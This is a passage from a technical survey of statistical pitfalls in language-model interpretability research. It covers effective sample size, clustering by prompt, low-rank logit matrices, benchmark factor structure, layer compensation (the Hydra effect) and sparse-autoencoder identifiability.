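$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

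where $\lambda_i$ is again the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The formula is the same as for $R_k$ in the theory of harmless interpolation, except that it covers all the directions instead of only the low-variance ones. For 4,096 directions with variances $\lambda_i = 1/i$, the participation ratio is about 48.

More dialogues of the same kind increase the effective sample size but leave the true participation ratio unchanged. A researcher could have a million independent prompts whose activations vary mainly in 48 directions, or 100 prompts whose activations vary in nearly 99. (A model's outputs can also vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests.)

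A low participation ratio can mean that some directions have little variance or that a few have much more than the rest. Eight directions with variance 1 have a ratio of 8. Raising one of the variances to 10 lowers the ratio to 2.7, although no direction has become less active. Nadaf makes the same point about the curvature of a model's loss along eight directions in its weights. The participation ratio was 3.55 for directions associated with the misbehaviour and 7.12 for random ones. When Nadaf sorted both sets by curvature, each direction in the first set had more curvature than its random counterpart, and a few had far more, so the lower ratio did not mean that some of them were nearly flat.

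The ratio is also barely affected by rare directions. Suppose 50 directions have variance 1, and the value along another is zero except in one prompt in 1,000, where it is 10. The variance of this extra direction is about 0.1, so the participation ratio rises only from 50 to 50.2. But in that prompt, its value is ten times the typical size of any other coordinate and may determine what the model does.

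The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. A sample of 500 independent prompts has a 61% chance of containing no example of the rare direction, and 10,000 prompts would contain about ten. The relevant number for claims about such a direction is how many independent units activate it. The same applies to rare latents in a sparse dictionary, whose training data can contain billions of tokens from far fewer contexts.

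### Splitting and resampling by unit

The first practical step is to name the unit, ideally while collecting the data. Prompt families may be hard to identify in a public collection that has no record of how its creators wrote the prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for them by measuring the similarity between vectors that represent the prompts' meanings.

All the data from one unit should then go on the same side of the train-test split. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with 536 training prompts and 264 test prompts. Its largest training set had 1,606 examples, so some prompts must have supplied several.

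Splitting activations at random into training and held-out sets can greatly inflate a probe's score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe had to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. This was meant to be an uninformative control, but the probe's AUC was close to 1.0. Some activations had identical or nearly identical copies in both the training and held-out sets, so the probe could match them. Keeping all copies of an activation in the same set removed this leak.

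A leak can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when the split kept pairs together. Choosing a layer by its accuracy on the random split would therefore have meant ranking layers partly by how well the probe memorised.

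Sometimes grouping makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect mistakes, such as wrong units, in versions of the same problems. Keeping all versions of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models, which is good evidence that the probes hadn't memorised the problems. The study also trained probes on four types of mistake and tested them on a fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type, though the study had only five types.

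A dataset can have units at several levels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) built sentences from 340 contexts and varied the person described, for example from a man to a woman. It kept each context, and both sentences in each pair, on the same side of the train-test split. But the contexts combined 84 professions, traits and activities with at most 11 sentence frames. A test sentence can therefore share its profession with one training sentence and its frame with many others. If the claim is that a probe works on new wordings, the frames are the units, and a fair test would hold out whole frames. The study's check with paraphrased sentences partly addresses this concern.

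Confidence intervals should also treat the dialogue as the unit. To bootstrap by dialogue, a researcher draws 500 dialogues at random with replacement, keeps every token from each, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Drawing individual tokens instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

If the probe stays fixed and only the test dialogues vary, the interval shows how the probe's accuracy might change on other dialogues, but not how much the probe itself would change with different training data. To measure that, the researcher has to resample the training dialogues and retrain the probe each time, keeping all copies of a dialogue on the same side of the split.

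These methods become unreliable with few units. *GYROval* (2026) cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. Nadaf's sets of 83 and 52 units meet this minimum, but the set of 8 doesn't. With eight prompts, even a permutation test that flips the sign of each prompt's result has only $2^8 = 256$ arrangements, so its two-sided p-value can't be below 0.0078.

Researchers should report the number of units next to the number of observations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of incomplete reporting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the card omitted how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That figure is arguably more relevant, because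 users receive answers. Kaur recommends reporting the unit, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation and the effective size, but warns against putting the effective size into an exact binomial formula, which requires a real count of independent trials.

### Which unit is right

Statisticians disagree about how broad the units should be, partly because they have different claims in mind. Suppose one model answers 100 prompts 50 times each, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.3.

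| Claim | What could have been different | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| This model's average on these 100 prompts | The sampled answers | About 7,100 answers |
| This model's average on prompts of this kind | The prompts and the answers | About 320 answers |
| How other models do on prompts of this kind | The models, prompts and answers | One model |

If a claim covers only these prompts, differences between prompts add no sampling error. The variance of the average is then $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$, so the 5,000 answers estimate the average as precisely as about 7,100 independent ones would. If the claim covers prompts of this kind in general, the design effect is 15.7.

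Abadie, Athey and two other economists argue that the way researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment should determine the clusters, and that correlation within a group isn't enough to require clustering. They call the usual clustered standard errors "unnecessarily conservative" for average effects in a finite population. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) takes the more traditional view that every dataset is one random outcome of a process that could have produced others.

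Either approach can be reasonable in interpretability. A company that wants to know how a probe performs on a fixed list of prohibited requests can treat the list as complete. If a researcher writes 20 templates and claims that a network represents truth, the claim also covers sentences outside those templates, so the templates are the better unit to count.

Some datasets need to be clustered by two kinds of unit at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked language models up to 116 survey questions in the role of each of 2,700 invented people, which allows for up to 313,200 answers. Answers to the same question are related, as are answers from the same person. When the study clustered by both question and person, the large effects, such as that of a person's ideology, remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

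Claims about other models are the hardest to support, because studies usually include few models. *GYROval* notes that researchers who rank models should treat the models as clusters, and that with 11 to 20 of them, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Nadaf ran all 83 prompts on versions of a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Resampling those prompts can't show how the results would differ in another model, or even in the same model after a second round of fine-tuning. For comparisons between separately trained versions, Nadaf therefore estimated the variation between training runs and added it to the uncertainty from the prompts.

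## How redundancy in a model's behaviour changes the count

A researcher who samples two prompts independently still learns nothing from the second if the model's answer to it follows from answers already recorded. Whether that answer follows depends on the surrogate.

Take a linear surrogate without a constant term, which predicts a logit as $w\cdot a$. Each prompt supplies one equation for the weights. Suppose two prompts have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and logits 2 and 3, so that $w = (2,3)$. A third prompt with activation $(1,1)$ and logit 5 adds no constraint, because its equation is the sum of the other two. In general, if

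$$a_{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_i a_i \quad\text{and}\quad y_{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_i y_i,$$

then every $w$ that satisfies the old equations also satisfies the new one. If the third logit were 6, no linear surrogate would fit all three prompts. The third measurement can therefore refute the linear surrogate, but it can't narrow down its weights.

Repeating a prompt gives no new information if the researcher reads the logits directly, because the network computes the same logits each time, apart from rounding. If the researcher sees only sampled tokens, repetition reduces the noise in the estimated probabilities. For a token with probability 0.3, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.46 with 10,000. The prompt still supplies only one equation, however many samples are drawn.

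When answers are noisy, redundant prompts help the same way repeats do. If the activations of $n$ prompts span $r$ directions, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds an average of $\sigma^2 r/n$ to the squared error of a linear fit on those prompts. With 10,000 prompts, this is $0.41\sigma^2$ if the activations span 4,096 directions and $0.05\sigma^2$ if they span 500.

### The logit matrix

To find out how redundant the answers of real language models are, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged them in a *logit matrix*. Each row is a prompt $h$, and each column combines a continuation $f$ with a possible next token $z$. The entry is the logit of $z$ after the model has read $h$ and then $f$, measured from the average over the vocabulary $V$:

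$$L(h,(f,z)) = \log p(z\mid h,f) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z'\in V}\log p(z'\mid h,f).$$

The rank of this table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others. Its approximate rank is the number of independent rows needed to reproduce it within a stated error.

If every continuation were empty, the rank couldn't exceed the model's width, for example 4,096, because the model gets its logits by multiplying its final activation by a fixed matrix. This limit doesn't apply to longer continuations, because the model computes a new final activation for each combination of prompt and continuation. Golowich and colleagues show that if the final multiplication were the only constraint, the rank could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

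The researchers took about 10,000 prompts of 50 to 200 characters and 10,000 continuations of at most 150 characters from different Wikipedia passages. For each continuation, they kept the 50 most probable next tokens given that continuation alone. This gave a table with about 10,000 rows, one per prompt, and 500,000 columns, one per pair of continuation and token. They did this for five trained models with one to seven billion parameters, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Smaller tables built from scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text gave similar results.

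In each trained model, the singular values of the table fell roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was slightly above 0.5 for most of the tables, and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters. It was about 0.374 for an untrained one-billion-parameter OLMo.

Golowich and colleagues also replaced the table with low-rank approximations, at ranks from 5 to 500, and converted the approximate logits back into probabilities. They measured the error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities. For OLMo-7b, this error also fell as a power law as the rank increased, and the error for tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries followed a similar power law. In the smaller OLMo, the error dropped sharply early in training and then slowly rose, so some of the redundancy that appeared early later disappeared.

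If the table instead contained independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, theory implies that all 10,000 singular values would lie between about 607 and 807. The best rank-500 approximation would miss more than 93% of the table's squared size (the sum of its squared entries). The untrained OLMo is a stricter comparison than random noise because it shares the trained model's architecture.

Golowich and colleagues also tested whether the relations between prompts hold for other continuations. When they shuffled the tokens among the continuations to make nonsense, the relations largely held. They then wrote each of 50 new prompts as a weighted sum of 40,000 others and used the weights to predict the next token at each of 15 steps of new text. These predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint, or of the same model restricted to the last five tokens.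 This is good evidence that the redundancy isn't specific to the continuations in the table. But the method needed a lot of data, because fitting the weights took about 500,000 logits for each new prompt.

Most entries in the table also pair a prompt with a continuation on an unrelated subject. After 100 characters about something else, the next token may depend very little on the prompt, so the rows could be more alike than they would be in ordinary text.

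### A rank for a stated error

If the singular values fell to zero after the 500th, the rank would be 500. A power law has no such cutoff. The best approximation of rank $r$ misses a share

$$\frac{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

of the table's squared size, so a researcher has to choose an acceptable error before naming a rank.

The exponent $\alpha$ determines whether the required rank keeps growing with the table. The sum of $i^{-2\alpha}$ over infinitely many rows is finite only if $\alpha > 1/2$. In that case, for any given error, some fixed rank is enough however large the table becomes. If $\alpha$ is below $1/2$, a small enough error needs a rank that grows in proportion to the table. Here are the shares missed if the singular values follow an exact power law.

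| Rank | $\alpha = 0.536$, 10,000 rows | $\alpha = 0.536$, unlimited rows | $\alpha = 0.374$, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| 50 | 45% | 72% | 80% |
| 500 | 24% | 61% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 52% | 18% |

With an exponent of 0.374, an approximation of any fixed rank would miss 100% of a table with unlimited rows. An exponent of 0.536 is only a weak form of low rank, because an approximation would still need a rank of about 40 trillion to miss just 10% of such a table.

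These figures probably understate how redundant the trained models are, because Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of their fit and because an error in the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes the model's predictions. However, Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tended to fall slightly as the tables grew. The exponent is so close to one half that a slight fall could reverse the conclusion about unlimited tables.

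In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) also found that the error falls slowly as the rank increases. The average absolute error in the logits of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. Their proof that an algorithm can learn such a model efficiently requires the error to fall much faster.

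### The free numbers in a low-rank table

Suppose that the table had a rank of exactly 500. Someone could write out 500 independent rows in full, which takes 250 million numbers. Each of the other 9,500 rows is a weighted sum of those 500, so it takes only 500 weights, or 4.75 million for all of them. The total is about 255 million, or 5% of the table's five billion entries. For a table with $a$ rows, $b$ columns and rank $r$, the count is

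$$rb + r(a-r) = r(a+b-r).$$

Redundancy reduces the number of independent measurements. One more prompt would supply 500,000 logits, but 500 well-chosen ones would determine that prompt's weights and therefore all its other logits. Redundancy also reduces the number of parameters needed to predict the model's behaviour, because the same 500 numbers describe the prompt's whole row. Since both counts fall together, whether the data can justify a surrogate depends on whether its own parameter count falls too.

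For example, a researcher might predict a single logit from activations of width 4,096, using 10,000 prompts whose activations span only 500 directions. The prompts supply 500 independent equations. A surrogate restricted to those directions has 500 weights, and the data determine all of them, leaving the other 9,500 prompts to test it. A full-width surrogate has 3,596 further combinations of weights that the data do not determine. Both surrogates make the same predictions for new prompts within the 500 directions, but they can differ on prompts outside those directions or after an intervention that moves an activation outside them.

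The count also helps show whether the approximations in the logit matrix experiment fitted well only because they were flexible. At rank 500, the number of free parameters is 20% of the number of entries in the smallest OLMo-7b matrix but only 5% in the largest. If flexibility alone explained the fit, the fit should have become much worse as the matrix grew. The similar power laws suggest that most of the fit has another cause.

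However, a low-rank table doesn't guarantee a small surrogate for all possible text. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model's logit matrices have rank at most $r$ exactly when a simple recurrent network with a state of $r$ numbers can reproduce the model. That network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. With a state of 500 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices for a single position contain 25 billion numbers, more than three times OLMo-7b's parameter count. Finding the right numbers can also be hard. Some rank-2 models encode a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve from sampled text, although it can be solved efficiently from exact logits.

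### Common factors in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores form a similar table, with a row for each language model and a column for each test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in the largest blocks without gaps. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, a table of rank 2 gave the lowest error, and their best method had a median error of 4.6 points. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's public results to within 3.93 points. They note that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, so this error is roughly the size of the discrepancies in the data.

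A table of this size has 430 free numbers at rank 2, or one for every six scores. At rank 13 it has 2,652, more than the number of scores. The best rank for prediction therefore depends partly on how many scores are available, and a fuller table might support a higher one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting for each model and one version of each benchmark. If they had kept near-duplicates, a low rank would partly have reflected repeated measurements of the same thing.

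Other studies also find a few common factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed cybersecurity tasks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 44 language tasks themselves in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

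| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Over 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 1 | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | About 85% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, principal components absorb the errors specific to each test, while factor models separate them out. The number of factors also depends on the stopping rule. Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors partly to reach 85% of the variance. These factors were still useful for prediction. Using scores on 12 tasks, the team reconstructed the full results of 20 held-out models with a mean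 squared error of 0.095, on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1.

Small samples can make scores look redundant when they aren't. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared. But the 64% comes from only four models, and with so few models and benchmarks, the first component would on average explain at least half of the variance even if the scores were unrelated Gaussian values. Krakauer calls the results provisional and notes that later models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

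A benchmark with redundant questions can be shortened. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted a model's full score from 5% of the questions, using the results of 30 other models to fit the prediction. They chose questions that were informative about the total score but not about one another. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this means fitting 50 weights and a constant to 30 observations, so they used ridge regression to limit the effective parameter count. Including products of pairs of questions adds another 1,225 terms, but it improved the predictions except when there were very few models to fit.

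These results are about differences between models. A common factor can predict which of 84 models will score higher on a new test, but it is weak evidence about how redundant any one model's answers are, and it doesn't show how that model produces them.

### Pathways that compensate for one another

Redundancy inside a network makes it harder to work out which part produces the behaviour. Suppose two pathways always carry the same value $u$, and the output is $w_1u + w_2u$. The output determines the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but neither weight, however many prompts the researcher tries. Removing one pathway would normally reveal its weight, but it may not if the other pathway changes in response.

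In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such changes in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and used two methods to measure each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to that logit. Researchers can calculate it by passing the layer's output through the model's final matrix, with the normalisation held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the logit after they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute. McGrath and colleagues averaged the total effect over 15 replacement prompts because individual replacements were noisy.

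For most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the logit than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, also reduced it less when an attention layer that had been raising it was removed.

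At the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer's direct effect were 10, removing it would lower the logit by only 3. The later compensation was also quite predictable from the layer's direct effect, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32.

Earlier work found similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suggested that training with dropout caused it. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Their results cover one model, one kind of prompt and whole layers, so they don't show how common compensation is elsewhere.

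The following idealised networks all output $u$ when intact. A backup pathway contributes nothing until the other one is missing, and then contributes $u$.

| Network | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each contribute half | $u/2$ | $u/2$ | 0 |
| A does the work alone | 0 | $u$ | 0 |
| A does the work, B is the backup | $u$ | $u$ | 0 |
| B does the work, A is the backup | $u$ | $u$ | 0 |

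The output of the intact network can't separate any of these. Removing pathways separates the first two, but the last two give the same output in every test. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to record what each pathway contributes while the network is intact, which the direct effect measures.

Compensation also increases the number of measurements needed. If effects added up, removing each of the model's 32 attention layers once would be enough. Checking every pair for compensation takes another 496 removals, and some backups may appear only after two layers have been removed. A surrogate fitted to single removals would tend to underestimate the damage from removing a layer and its backup together.

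### Predictions that would separate the two effects

Redundancy loosens the limit on a surrogate's size if a large surrogate needs no more data than a small one to predict redundant behaviour. Researchers could test this by fitting surrogates to sampled answers, with a suitable penalty on the weights, and measuring error on new prompts of the same kind. If so, the number of prompts needed for a given error should depend on the approximate rank and hardly at all on the width. For example, two models with an approximate rank of 500 at the same stated error should need similar numbers of prompts, even if one has a width of 4,096 and the other 8,192. If the wider model consistently needed about twice as many, the nominal parameter count would still matter.

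Redundancy tightens the limit if thousands of extra prompts leave the surrogate's weights as uncertain as before. Researchers could test this by fitting a full-width surrogate to exact logits from 500 prompts, using no penalty and starting from several sets of random weights. They would then add 9,500 prompts whose activations and answers are close to weighted sums of those from the first 500, and fit the surrogates again. If the extra prompts are redundant, the surrogates' outputs should differ from one another as much as before on unfamiliar prompts and interventions.

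The disagreement might shrink instead, because under a power law some variation lies outside any fixed number of directions. Researchers would then have to count part of that variation as new information, even if a rank-500 approximation already predicted the model's ordinary behaviour well.

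## Whether more data pin down a sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionaries need no labels, so researchers can train them on as much text as they have the compute to run through a network. How plentiful the data are depends on what counts as one observation. Some features of a dictionary stay undetermined no matter how much text researchers add.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The activations have width $d = 2{,}304$ and each dictionary has $m = 73{,}728$ latents, so each dictionary has $2md + m + d$, or about 340 million, parameters. The training data were 500 million tokens of web pages, split into about 977,000 windows of 512 tokens.

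| Unit of observation | Observations | Parameters | Observations per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number in an activation | 1.15 trillion | 340 million | 3,390 |
| One token | 500 million | 340 million | 1.5 |
| One window | 977,000 | 340 million | 0.003 |
| One token on which an average latent fires | 1.09 million | 4,609 | 235 |
| One token on which a very rare latent fires | 500 | 4,609 | 0.1 |

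The data look ample in the first row and far too scarce in the third. For most purposes, the effective sample size lies between the number of tokens and the number of windows. If tokens in the same window had an average correlation of 0.1, the design effect would reduce the 500 million tokens to the equivalent of about 9.6 million independent ones, or one for every 35 parameters.

The last two rows concern a single latent, which has 2,304 weights that determine when it fires, 2,304 that set its direction, and one bias. With 160 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about a million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, so a latent just above that limit is trained on about 500 tokens.

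If a researcher already knew which tokens a rare latent fires on, 500 of them could be enough to find its direction. Suppose each activation is the sum of 160 latents with equal strengths and unrelated directions. The researcher averages the 500 activations in which the rare latent fires and subtracts the overall average. The rare latent keeps its full strength, while the squared length of everything else shrinks to about $159/500 = 0.32$ of the rare latent's squared length. The result has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1.32} = 0.87$ with the true direction. With 50 tokens, the similarity would be only 0.49. A latent for an obscure subject may fire many times in a few documents, with the same other latents active each time, and then 500 tokens might give no better an estimate than 50 independent ones.

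In practice, the groups of tokens that belong together are not known in advance. Training has to find the groups and the directions at the same time, and it is much harder to guarantee that it will find the right ones.

### A bound on reconstruction error

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, calculated how far a dictionary's error on its training data can be from its expected error on new data. One version of their result limits each activation to $k$ active latents and defines the cost of dictionary $D$ on activation $a$ as

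$$f_a(D) = \min_{z\ \text{with at most}\ k\ \text{non-zero entries}}\ \tfrac12\lVert a - Dz\rVert^2.$$

If we scale the activations to length at most 1, this loss can't exceed 0.5, because setting every strength to zero already keeps it within that limit.

The proof uses the same kind of worst-case argument as the bound for probes, with a finite grid of dictionaries in place of the set of possible probes. The grid needs about $(3/\epsilon)^{dm}$ points to come within $\epsilon$ of every possible set of $m$ latents. Dictionaries with nearly the same latents have nearly the same loss, so a guarantee for the grid also covers the dictionaries between its points.

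The logarithm of the grid's size enters the bound, which turns the exponent $dm$ into a factor. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, the difference between training cost and expected cost is at most

$$3c\sqrt{\frac{\beta\log n}{n}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\beta+x}{n}}, \qquad \beta = dm\,\log\!\left(12\sqrt{\frac{8k}{1-\delta}}\right), \qquad c=\frac{1}{\sqrt8}.$$

The number $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if some set of $k$ latents is almost linearly dependent. Doubling either the width of the activations or the number of latents doubles $\beta$, so the same guarantee takes slightly more than twice as many tokens. Doubling the number of active latents from 160 to 320 increases $\beta$ by only about 5%.

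For the Gemma dictionary, $dm$ is about 170 million. The bound leaves out the encoder because it assumes each activation gets the best possible strengths. With $k = 160$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound at 500 million independent tokens is about 7.5, which is useless for a cost that can't exceed 0.5. Bringing the bound below 0.5 would take about 140 billion independent tokens, and reaching 0.05 would take about 17 trillion.

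This doesn't show that the dictionary overfits, because Gribonval and colleagues describe their method as somewhat crude, and for principal component analysis it gives much worse results than methods designed for that problem. The training loss is a more direct check. Training on this scale usually uses each token once, so the loss on each new batch is close to held-out error. It may be slightly too low if training shuffles the tokens, because earlier batches may have included other tokens from the same windows. But a dictionary that had only memorised its tokens would do noticeably badly on the next batch.

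### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Even a perfect bound on reconstruction error wouldn't show that the latents point in the right directions, because different dictionaries can have the same expected error. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle, and a dictionary covers it with eight evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. Rotating all eight by the same angle leaves the expected error unchanged. In a small sample, one angle will fit slightly better by chance. More data remove that advantage, making the choice of angle more arbitrary.

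Real networks seem to contain structures like this. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and dictionary latents respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary whose basic units were blocks of 16 directions, and a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As an edge turned through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop. The number of single-direction latents in such a loop depends on how finely a researcher chooses to divide it.

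Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four current kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. The four differ mainly in how they limit latent activity. TopK, for example, uses a fixed number of latents for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch.

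In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to identify them. Assuming that all four methods had similar amounts of data, a shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the other three failures.

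In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The distribution of feature frequencies explains much of this gap. The probability that a feature was active ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data without learning most of the features, and learning the rest would reduce the training loss only slightly. More data would supply more examples of a rare feature, but the feature's share of the loss would stay the same.

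The features in this artificial test were active independently of one another, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma's activations on the measures available there. But independence should make features easier to separate, so the failures are hard to dismiss.

### The number of active latents

In that test, the researchers knew how many features were active on average. For a real network, they have to choose that number, and a wrong choice can make the wrong directions fit better than the right ones.

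Suppose a network has two features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. Some tokens contain only $f_1$, others contain both, and none contains $f_2$ alone. A researcher trains a dictionary with two latents and allows one to be active at a time. The correct dictionary, with latents along $f_1$ and $f_2$, has a squared error of 1 on every token that contains both features. A dictionary with latents along $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ has no error. Its second latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $f_2$, and training on more of these tokens will not bring it closer.

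If the researcher allows two active latents, both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, so reconstruction error no longer favours the wrong one but still can't identify the right one. In fact, any two directions that enclose the data can reproduce every activation in that plane.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that autoencoders with too few active latents mixed correlated features because this improved reconstruction. With too many, the autoencoders learned other solutions that also mixed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most dictionaries in common use allow too few active latents.

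Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features. Here they measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each feature and its best-matching latent.

| Autoencoder | Recovery, 20 active | Recovery, 100 active | Variance explained, 20 / 100 active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 90 / 95 |
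| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 84 / 89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 80 / 89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 77 / 84 |

Allowing more active latents helped in every case, though two settings are too few to find the best number. The choice of autoencoder mattered at least as much. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained about as much variance as TopK with 20, but its recovery was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for TopK.

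### Dictionaries with random parts

Because nobody knows the right directions in a language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose training they restricted. In one, they set every latent's direction at random and trained only the encoder, which decides when latents fire. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and firing thresholds. In a third, *soft-frozen* version, they let the directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

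These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents on Gemma's layer 12.

| Dictionary | Variance explained (%) | Accuracy of best single latent (%) | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2 | 72.1 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 78.5 | 65.9 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57.0 | 69.2 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5 | 63.8 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or a programming language; guessing would give 50%. For the editing score, researchers replace some of the latents active on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan and its other answers about Paris stay the same.

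The team also asked a language model to describe 200 latents from each dictionary and to use each description to predict which passages would activate the latent. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random dictionaries match the trained ones, but their results are more mixed. Across three model layers, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing, and no single random version came close to them on every measure.

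The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still move towards real features. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, about 29 times the typical value for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any random starting point having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out close matches, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to reconstruct and edit activations reasonably well. When they raised the required similarity with the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the greatest similarity a latent can reach with a real feature to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

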